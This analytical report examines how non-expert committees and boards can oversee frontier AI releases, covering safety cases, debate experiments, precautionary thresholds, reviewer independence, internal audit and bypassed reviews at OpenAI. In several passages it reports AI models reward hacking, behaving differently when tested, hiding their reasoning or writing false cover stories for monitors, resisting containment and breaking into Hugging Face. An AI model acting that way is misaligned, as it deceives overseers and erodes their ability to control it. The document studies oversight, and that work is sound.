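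Another reply is that novices should treat experts as advisers who offer reasons, rather than as authorities whose word settles the matter. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a related definition from Goldman's later work, on which an expert is someone who can help laypeople cognitively. This approach suits a committee, which can question its evaluators at length. But the committee may prefer a specialist who explains things well to one who is right, and so overlook an inarticulate virologist who may be the only person to have noticed that the test left out the hardest step.

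### Safety cases: making the reasoning visible

A safety case puts an expert's advice into a form that others can inspect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument that must be defensible and that covers deployment in one particular setting. A common layout starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, explains why the smaller ones support it, and attaches evidence to each. Part of a case for releasing a model might look like this (the details are invented).

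| Part of the case | Example | What a lay reader can check | What takes expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Public release will not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack | Whether the claim covers the planned release, including any version with fewer safeguards | Whether it leaves out another serious danger |
| Argument | Novices fail mainly at one laboratory step, and a filter blocks help with that step | Whether the conclusion follows if the premises are true, and whether each premise has evidence | Whether novices really fail at that step |
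| Evidence | Forty specialists attacked the filter for two weeks and found no general way around it | Whether they attacked the version the company will release, and who chose and paid them | Whether they were skilled enough, and whether two weeks was long enough |

The checks in the third column are worth making. A careful lawyer could notice that the team had tested an older filter, or that two supposedly separate safeguards both depend on the same piece of software. A lay reader can also ask what would make the case no longer hold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already includes a similar commitment to document why the company accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If one of those conditions is that someone finds a general way around the filter, a committee will know to reopen the decision when that happens.

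A lay reader can approve a tidy argument whose central premise is false. A danger that the document omits is harder to spot, because nothing in the text indicates it. Experts can miss it too, as they did with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A well-organised document may also make a committee overconfident, because good structure is the part its members can best appreciate.

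OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 on safety documentation for training runs try to guard against this. The documents should cover three layers of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated agents look for flawed training tasks that a model could exploit for a high score, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
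- **Containment.** Several layers of security surround the model, attackers keep testing them, and the company keeps records of the model's actions that no one can alter.
- **Monitoring.** If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

Once OpenAI's training team has written its case, a different team member writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can reportedly veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them.

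The dissent report gives a committee of novices a dispute it would otherwise lack. If the critic raises twelve problems and the training team answers only seven, a director who understands none of them can still refuse to proceed until someone deals with the other five.

The vetoes help most if the people who hold them examine different evidence. Suppose each of three leaders has a 40% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three rely on the same dissent report and the critic missed the flaw, that chance could be close to zero.

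### Debate: letting the experts check each other

AI researchers have tested a version of this idea in which two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. The researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would let a weak judge supervise strong debaters.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. It used two-answer questions about long passages of text. Only the debaters could read the passage, but they could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For AI judges the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive,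 which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

These judges, though, lacked information rather than the ability to understand it. Any of them could have answered most of the questions by reading the passage, and a genuine quotation gave them reliable evidence. A committee member, by contrast, can read an entire report on virology and still not know what it implies, and no software can mark a sentence in that report as good laboratory judgement.

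Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than having a single adviser argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was just less capable, which is closer to a committee's position.

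*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) then estimated how well supervision works as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisor. It treated oversight as a contest between the two and measured the gap in ability in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91% of the available points in a match, the supervisor succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game. It succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, one of which involved finding a backdoor hidden in computer code. The models in all these experiments are now old, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The decline in success as the gap grows is more worrying than the percentages themselves, because newer models would widen the gap for a human judge.

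Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Beth Barnes (who later founded METR) and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step fails, so the judge has no good reason to side with the honest debater. Christiano now sits on the SSC, so at least one of its directors knows the problem well.

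A committee today should give the critic the same resources as the training team. With the model, the computing power and several weeks, the critic can produce a counterexample that almost anyone can judge, such as a working way around the filter. If the critic gets only the finished report, there is little to attack except its wording.

### Precaution: acting without a verdict

A committee can also avoid some of the difficulty by requiring safeguards before it is sure a model is dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. That July, OpenAI did the same for biological risks with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that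 the model could help a novice cause severe harm. By December 2025, OpenAI was also planning as though its new models could pose a High risk in cybersecurity.

It is easier for reviewers to rule that a model might have crossed a threshold than that it has, because they only have to see that the evidence leaves room for doubt, not interpret it correctly. But a committee that doesn't recognise weak testing may still wrongly believe that it has ruled out a danger.

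A simple rule shows when precaution makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the harm they would avert if it does. Without safeguards, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. With them, the company pays *C*. It should therefore act when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

In the earlier example, a model that passed the test had a 9% chance of being dangerous if the testers had drawn out its abilities well and a 19% chance if they had not. The table shows the rule's recommendation in each case, assuming the safeguards would prevent a harm of 50.

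| Cost of safeguards | Cut-off | If the chance is 9% | If the chance is 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Apply safeguards | Apply safeguards |
| 7.5 | 15% | Do without | Apply safeguards |
| 12 | 24% | Do without | Do without |

The engineer's ability to tell good testing from bad matters only when the safeguards cost between 4.5 and 9.5. Suppose they cost 7.5. If the committee believes the risk is 9% when it is 19%, it accepts an expected loss of 9.5 to save 7.5. If it makes the opposite mistake, it spends 7.5 to avert an expected loss of 4.5. At a cost of 1, either estimate justifies the safeguards, and at 12, neither does, so the committee will make the right decision without the engineer.

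The actual cost of a safeguard is sometimes known. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced around the time of its Astra ruling adds about 20% in computing overhead. On a computing budget of $100 million, that would be $20 million. An attack that did $100 billion of damage would cost far more, but a model with the capability to carry out such an attack wouldn't necessarily be used for one. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone would use a capable model this way, and that monitoring would stop half of the attempts. Monitoring a capable model would then avert an expected $500 million of damage. The cut-off for the probability that the model has the capability would be 4%, so both estimates would justify the monitoring. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, the cut-off would be 40%, and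 neither estimate would justify it.

With precaution, the committee's members may no longer need to know exactly what the model can do, but they still need someone who understands who might attack and how well the safeguards would work. They also have to decide whose losses count, because the company pays for the safeguards while other people would suffer most of the harm. With a cost of 1 and a harm of 50, a company that counted only a tenth of the harm would set its cut-off at 20% instead of 2%, and would release the model without safeguards on either estimate.

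Precaution is easiest to defend when the response does little harm or is temporary. A filter on questions about pathogens inconveniences some biologists. Halting development of a company's best model is far more disruptive, and few executives would do it on a 9% chance. A short pause falls between the two and gives specialists time to investigate. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, restricting some of the work on it 25 days before reaching a firm conclusion.

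### When the model knows more than any expert

All of these remedies assume that somebody understands the danger, even if the committee doesn't, and that may not last. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. The models had not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field, but the sources described them as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

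Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. A board committee hearing both groups would have to choose between experts who disagree, as Goldman described. His test of interests somewhat favours the employees, since anyone who owns shares in the company has a financial reason to keep quiet. But the sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they had seen. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

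A committee could ask a more capable model to explain itself, but most of the evidence people use to judge human experts would fail. A model that argues better than any person will win the argument whether or not it is right. Asking copies of it for a second opinion would add little, because they would probably agree with it regardless, as a guru's followers do. Reading its reasoning may not help either. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

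Non-experts can still rely on track records for some questions. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody has to trust either of them because a computer checked every step. No such check exists for a claim that a model is safe, and a record of good behaviour doesn't prove the claim if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

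In the earlier calculation, the test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models. If very capable models could hide their abilities so well that the test also flagged only 10% of dangerous models, a pass would leave the reviewers' estimate of the chance of danger at 30%, where it started, however many specialists had signed the report. The decision would then depend on that starting estimate, the harm the reviewers feared and what would be lost by holding the model back.

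Some insiders would keep such models within the companies, which protects the public from misuse by customers. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were also unreleased, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI has proposed that all developers limit how far their systems may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. If the limit were low enough, this would stop development while human reviewers could still judge the evidence. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the limit or what a developer would have to do to pass.

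## Are the reviewers independent, and what do they get to see?

OpenAI's executives choose the committee that advises them on whether a model is too dangerous to release, and they can reject its advice. The board committee that oversees those executives is more independent, but it relies on them to brief it on test results. The advisory committee may therefore understand a danger but lack the authority to act on it, and the board committee may never hear about it.

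### Who appoints the Safety Advisory Group

Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair and can renew the members' one-year terms. OpenAI wants this arrangement to preserve experience and bring in fresh perspectives. But a member who opposes a launch may later need the CEO's approval to keep their seat, and they could have this in mind even if nobody threatens them.

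The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so the leadership also picks the person who settles disagreements inside the group. The appendix has no rules on dismissing members early, on their pay or shares, or on conflicts of interest, and it doesn't give the group its own staff or budget. OpenAI is stricter with outsiders. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for evaluators from other organisations.

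The rule that lets the leadership decide without the SAG makes sense in an emergency. If a model starts attacking other companies' servers, executives should be able to shut it down without waiting for a meeting. But the rule also covers launches. OpenAI could instead let its leadership shut down a model without the SAG's advice but require that advice before a launch.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's ability to override the SAG. That would be an improvement, but a smaller one than it appears if the appointment rules stayed the same, because a CEO who disliked a veto could replace the members responsible for it when their terms ended. The leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, on which the SAG only makes a recommendation.

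OpenAI plans to revise the framework, most of which dates back to 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the revision may change these rules. When OpenAI announced the revision in August, it discussed monitoring, alignment and security but gave no new rules for the SAG. The April 2025 rules appear to be the latest OpenAI has published on how it appoints the group.

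### How the other bodies compare

| Body | Who chooses its members | Ties to the company | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | The CEO or a delegate, for renewable one-year terms | Members are OpenAI leaders | Makes recommendations |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Members are directors, some of whom also sit on the for-profit company's board | Can halt a release |
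| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Anthropic | Is an employee | Decides jointly with the CEO |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, for one-year terms | Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic | None directly, but it elects directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google DeepMind | Senior staff lead them | Review projects and recommend safety measures |

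The SSC's directors don't depend on OpenAI's executives for a job, and the committee's powers are legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's newest member, Paul Christiano, will attend the for-profit company's board as a non-voting observer, as Kolter already does. Directors who sit on both boards have a harder task, since they may consider profits in one meeting but must ignore them in the other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, also sat on the Foundation's board when the company restructured in October 2025. He may have a say in who oversees him unless he steps aside from those decisions.

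Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO together decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. A CEO can't ignore this officer as easily as OpenAI's leadership can ignore the SAG. But the officer was an employee without a guaranteed term, and Jared Kaplan, the officer at the time, had a large stake in the company.

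The officer's authority also depends on how demanding the policy is. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 for retreating from Anthropic's earlier commitments to pause, and urged the company to restore them. Even an officer with complete control over how to apply a policy can't use it to order a pause it no longer requires.

Anthropic's trustees are more independent than anyone else in the table, since they own no shares and choose their own successors. They don't rule on individual models, though. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, so the trustees can influence a release only indirectly and slowly. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

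Google DeepMind has published little about how it appoints or removes the members of its councils. In April 2025, Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council recommended safety measures, while a separate Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by the chief operating officer and Helen King, a senior director, reviewed projects. King was also one of the three executives who presented the third version of the company's safety framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). People with that experience are natural reviewers of models, but they would find it awkward to conclude that the framework itself was inadequate.

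### What a reviewer stands to lose

Owning shares in the company gives a reviewer a financial reason to approve a release, even if nobody pressures them. Suppose a reviewer owns $5 million of stock, and delaying a model would reduce the company's value by 2%. The delay would cost the reviewer $100,000. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless, the reviewer's expected loss from releasing it is only $5,000.

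If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage to other people, the expected harm to them is $10 million. The reviewer would still be better off financially by approving the release, unless the chance of disaster were above 2%. (All these numbers are invented.)

Shares give reviewers some reason to be careful, because a catastrophe could ruin the company. But reviewers can't lose more than they own, so they may lose the same amount whether a disaster kills a thousand people or a million. Many people who work on AI safety care a great deal about that difference and took the job because of it. A company that relies on their conscience should at least avoid giving them a financial reason to ignore it.

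### What information reaches them

OpenAI's published rules tell outsiders more about which documents the reviewers receive than about what they can find out for themselves.

| | SAG | SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares its information? | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Company leadership, in briefings and reports |
| Can it order tests? | Yes, it can request any further study | No explicit rule, though the Foundation can ask the company for staff and models |
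| Can it see raw results? | Probably, since it reviews "all other relevant materials" | No explicit rule |
| Does it review models that only staff use? | Yes, if they are agents that substantially advance capabilities, and it may examine other decisions on internal use | It oversees decisions on internal use |
| Can it speak to evaluators alone? | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

The SAG is well placed to look beyond the reports it receives. Its members work at the company, and a confident chair could probably get a test transcript or talk informally with an evaluator. But doing so is up to them, and evaluators may be less frank with a committee of senior colleagues.

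The SSC receives evidence less directly. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, the company said its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can also demand reports, but those come from the leadership too. If executives have misunderstood a test result, they will probably pass the mistake on to the directors.

Incidents follow a different route. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a response plan in which staff assess an incident's severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The published description doesn't name the SAG or the SSC among them. OpenAI may well inform both in practice, but the message board that agents built in May 2026 shows how easily a warning can stay with the team that noticed it.

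### Why a summary can't reveal its own gaps

A careful reader can find contradictions and weak arguments in a summary, but not a test result that its writers left out. A team that found something worrying and didn't mention it can write the same summary as a team that found nothing worrying.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, and that evaluators notice such a problem 80% of the time. If they always report what they notice, a clean summary lowers the chance of a problem to about 5%. If half of the problems they notice are left out of the summary, a clean one lowers it only to about 13%. The committee can't tell which figure applies by reading the summary more closely, because that depends on how the company produced it.

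Important caveats can be lost before they reach directors even if nobody hides anything. An evaluator's notes become a team's report, which becomes a recommendation, which becomes a briefing for directors. If 90% of the important caveats survive each of these three steps, only about 73% reach the directors. The people who cut the rest may be trying to help, since busy directors want short documents. They will tend to cut whatever seems minor or uncertain, and early signs of a new danger often seem both.

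Directors could never read everything, so giving it all to them wouldn't solve the problem. They could ask for a complete list of the tests that staff started, including any they abandoned, and compare it with the tests in the report. A director with no technical training could see which tests were missing and ask why.

Someone independent could also read a random sample of the records. If a model misbehaved in 5% of its test sessions, 60 randomly chosen sessions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one case. At 1%, the chance falls to 45%, and a sample that size would almost never catch something that happened once in 10,000 sessions. To find rare behaviour, reviewers need automated searches of all the records, and somebody other than management should decide what to search for.

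### The case for insiders

The best argument for internal reviewers is that they can act on knowledge nobody else has. An engineer who has spent months with a model knows which tests kept crashing, which scores vary between runs, and which odd behaviour the team has stopped noticing. An outsider given the same files might take weeks to learn which ones mattered. Insiders can also see material that would be dangerous to share widely, such as working attacks on common software or details of how the company protects its models.

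Internal reviewers can also act before a model is finished, sometimes within an hour. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. No outside committee could convene that quickly, and a review before release would come months too late.

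Insiders do sometimes make substantial sacrifices for security. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff who have seen a model misbehave may be more worried than any outsider, and their managers know they could resign.

Strict independence would also exclude many of the people who understand the subject. Christiano knows OpenAI's methods partly because he used to work there. When the SSC gained his expertise, the US government lost some of it, because he recused himself from its model evaluations. Few people have his expertise, and a rule against any connection with an AI company might leave a committee with nobody who knew which questions to ask.

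This is a strong case for having insiders gather the evidence, interpret it and stop a model in an emergency, but a much weaker one for letting the CEO choose and replace them. An engineer would understand the model just as well if the board had to approve the engineer's removal from the committee. Insiders can also become too used to a system to notice what is strange about it, and their speed is useful only if they recognise the problem.

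### Internal audit

Companies in other industries address part of this problem with internal audit, a team that neither builds the product nor manages its risks. The team checks the work of those who do and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the profession to the 1930s and describes the practice as now standard in listed companies and banks. The paper found little evidence that AI developers had such a team checking their governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

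The SAG can't do this job at OpenAI without auditing itself, because it oversees the framework's design and also applies the framework to each model. OpenAI's outside information security auditors check things like how well it protects its models from theft, not whether it judged a model's dangers correctly. The company also assesses its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, based on factors that its legal department considers. That assessment could reveal a broken rule, but OpenAI doesn't commit to having anyone independent of management carry it out.

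An audit team starts by identifying the company's main risks and listing everything it could examine. Its head, the chief audit executive, then proposes a plan for the coming months, and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues divide the possible work into three levels and compare what each would involve. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Example of what auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
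|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a hacking test rewards cheating | Fast | High | High |
| Systems around the model | Whether an alert reaches someone who can stop the test | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the SAG reviewed every model it should have, and what happened to its objections | Slowly | Low | Low |

A company that wants to save money will be tempted to audit only its governance. Auditors could then confirm that the SAG had met, read every report and recorded its reasons, without discovering that the tests were worthless. If they audit only the models, new ways of tricking a model can quickly make the findings obsolete, and a perfect test result doesn't stop someone from stealing the model. Gomez and colleagues think that combining the levels gives the most durable assurance but costs the most in total, although auditors can save some effort by reusing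 evidence.

The company also has to decide whether to use its own staff, outsiders or both. An in-house team knows the systems and keeps confidential information within the company, but its members may hesitate to criticise their colleagues. A fully outsourced team is more independent but poses a greater security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. A virologist could then examine the biology tests without seeing anything about the company's hacking research.

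Annual audits, which are common elsewhere, would be too slow on their own. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers put out a major release roughly every 110 days, so about three models could reach the public between audits. They recommend varying the frequency by subject. A yearly check might be enough for the rules on who can approve a launch, while auditors could watch the monitoring system continuously and examine an unusual decision as soon as it happened.

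Auditors would need much more than the documents that go to the board. Access could range from policies and organisation charts to incident records, staff interviews, test outputs and code. A right to interview evaluators in private and read the original results would give the SSC a source of information besides the leadership. More access also means more ways for secrets to leak. Companies can limit that risk by giving auditors different levels of clearance, letting them read sensitive files only in a secure environment, or restricting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

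The main drawback is likely to be the demand on staff. Auditing a dangerous-capability test takes scarce specialists who could otherwise be designing one. Frequent audits also take up the time of the safety staff they are meant to support. Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI companies, warned that it might be hard to keep auditors independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. If the CEO can hire and dismiss the chief audit executive, internal audit will have the same weakness as the SAG, so the board would have to control that appointment and the audit budget.

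An audit can establish that a committee never saw an important result, or that a safeguard doesn't work as the company claimed, but it can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Auditors who advised on that would soon be checking their own decisions.

### Channels for staff

The evaluator who ran a test is the person most likely to know what a summary of it omits. Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports. Employees may also request the summary, and an evaluator could compare it with what they remember finding, which no director can do.

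This check works only if evaluators think to ask. OpenAI's limits on highly sensitive information may most affect evaluations of biology and hacking. The framework doesn't require the company to pass a concern on to the SSC, although California's whistleblower rules may get the concern to the directors anyway.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. The option of going to the board is important because the officer helps make the decisions that staff are most likely to complain about.

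In a small team, anonymity offers less protection than it seems to. If three people ran a test and one of them reports that the results are missing from the summary, their manager can quickly guess who it was. Evaluators also have to be fairly sure before they accuse colleagues of breaking a safety policy, and many worrying results are ambiguous.

A company could ask every evaluator, for every model, to confirm that the final report reflects what they found and to attach any disagreement. These statements would go to the board committee with the report. An evaluator with doubts could then note them briefly on a routine form instead of having to become a whistleblower.

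## What happened when review bodies were bypassed, overruled or disbanded?

In most of the known cases, the reviewers' knowledge made little difference because someone released a model without asking them, gave them too little time to test it, or reversed their decision. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, largely because several of its former executives and directors testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Other accounts come from anonymous staff, and OpenAI disputes some of them.

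### GPT-4 in India

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, formally had more power than today's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), because releases needed its approval. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine without that approval, and users didn't know they were using it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker.

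Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on OpenAI's board, learned of the test by chance when an employee asked her, as she was leaving a meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the CEO, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

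Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests in India had not used GPT-4. The company did not confirm that they had until after The New Yorker published its investigation, more than three years after the tests.

It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against it, but also that the company's leadership was unaware of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, in which case Altman may have had nothing to tell the directors. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's book about him, lists the test among the things he failed to tell the board, which implies that he knew.

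The DSB couldn't make Microsoft wait. Microsoft had a working copy of the model and a search engine to run it on, so it could break the approval rule without anyone's help. Having a virologist or a better hacking test would not have changed that. To enforce the rule, OpenAI would have needed a way to withhold the model until the DSB approved it, or a contract that penalized skipping the review.

### Three features and one approval

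The DSB also depended on others to report its decisions accurately. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher on the board, asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest (2025), an automated summary of a technology talk show. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the same numbers.

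Toner needed no technical knowledge to catch this, because she only had to compare Altman's claim with a record. The two unapproved features may have been harmless, and the DSB might have approved them if someone had asked. But directors who believed Altman would have thought reviewers had examined all three. If the DSB had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they would not have had to rely on Altman's account.

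The directors had a similar complaint about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account fits what the other directors described.

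### What Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo

The Indian test and a later dispute involved different models and different companies, though some accounts of the trial merge them. The later dispute was over whether Altman had tried to get GPT-4 Turbo past the DSB. OpenAI released that model in November 2023.

In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati said that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). McCauley made a similar allegation in her deposition and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

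It is harder to establish whether the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without one, Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom, but the judge reminded jurors that lawyers' statements are not facts. According to AI Directory's brief secondary account of Murati's testimony, she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and then made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

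If that is right, the review survived because Murati was suspicious and senior enough to check. A product manager would probably have believed the CEO's claim that the lawyers had approved an exemption. A rule that only the DSB could exempt a model, and only in writing, would have protected the review whoever heard the claim.

Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court reports don't include a specific reply about the legal clearance. An honest misunderstanding is possible, since people could easily have turned a lawyer's remark about one version of a model into a general clearance as they repeated it. But Murati had direct knowledge of the conversation and did not believe him. She now runs a rival AI company, but she had wanted Altman to stay as CEO in 2023, which makes a simple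 grudge less likely.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that a board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that Molo's version of events was true. When a lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI, he said he didn't need to know about it to judge what a nonprofit's directors should do. He was probably right, because people don't need to understand AI to see why a company should not skip its own review, whatever the model can do.

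On 18 May 2026 the trial jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims without deciding whether Altman had misled anyone about a safety review. Musk said he would appeal.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI did review GPT-4o in 2024, but in a hurry. Its leadership had set a launch date in May, and staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed up a new testing procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. One of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

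OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said the team had completed all the testing on a compressed timetable, that this was "just not the best way to do it", and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

These accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ over whether a completed test is good enough if the testers had to rush. Under the European Code, 20 business days was later deemed appropriate for most tests. That is about four times as long as these testers had, and they could have spent much of the extra time on elicitation.

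OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's voice features until the autumn because safety tests were continuing, so at least part of the launch could wait, and the launch party doesn't prove that the company would have ignored a bad result. But an evaluator who finds an ambiguous result a few days before a party has to decide whether it justifies disrupting everyone's plans. More expertise might have helped the testers choose what to check first, but they mostly needed three more weeks to run the tests.

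### When the board dismissed the CEO

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed CEO Sam Altman, but its decision was reversed within days. Formally, the board controlled the company and could remove the CEO whenever it chose, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors.

Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", and not on a single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had sent the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what the CEO told them, which they thought was intolerable because the nonprofit structure only worked if the leadership kept the board informed.

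Staff then threatened to leave en masse, and Altman returned with a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, according to Fortune (2024).

Several of the people who brought Altman back shared the directors' doubts about him but put the company's survival first. Murati pressed the board for a fuller explanation and wanted him to stay because she feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever tried to save the company by signing a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had supported his return because she thought the company might otherwise disintegrate.

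A board's power to dismiss a CEO is therefore weaker than it looks if using it could destroy the organisation. OpenAI's staff could have left in 2023, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the much smaller power to delay a model, which would be easier to use than the 2023 directors' power because delaying one model by a month wouldn't put everyone's job at risk.

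The episode is weaker evidence of how a board would fare if it stopped a dangerous model. Toner testified that the directors were not primarily worried about the safety of ChatGPT. They could not point to a test result suggesting that a particular model might help someone build a weapon. Staff might have reacted differently to a specific danger than to a general complaint about the CEO's candour.

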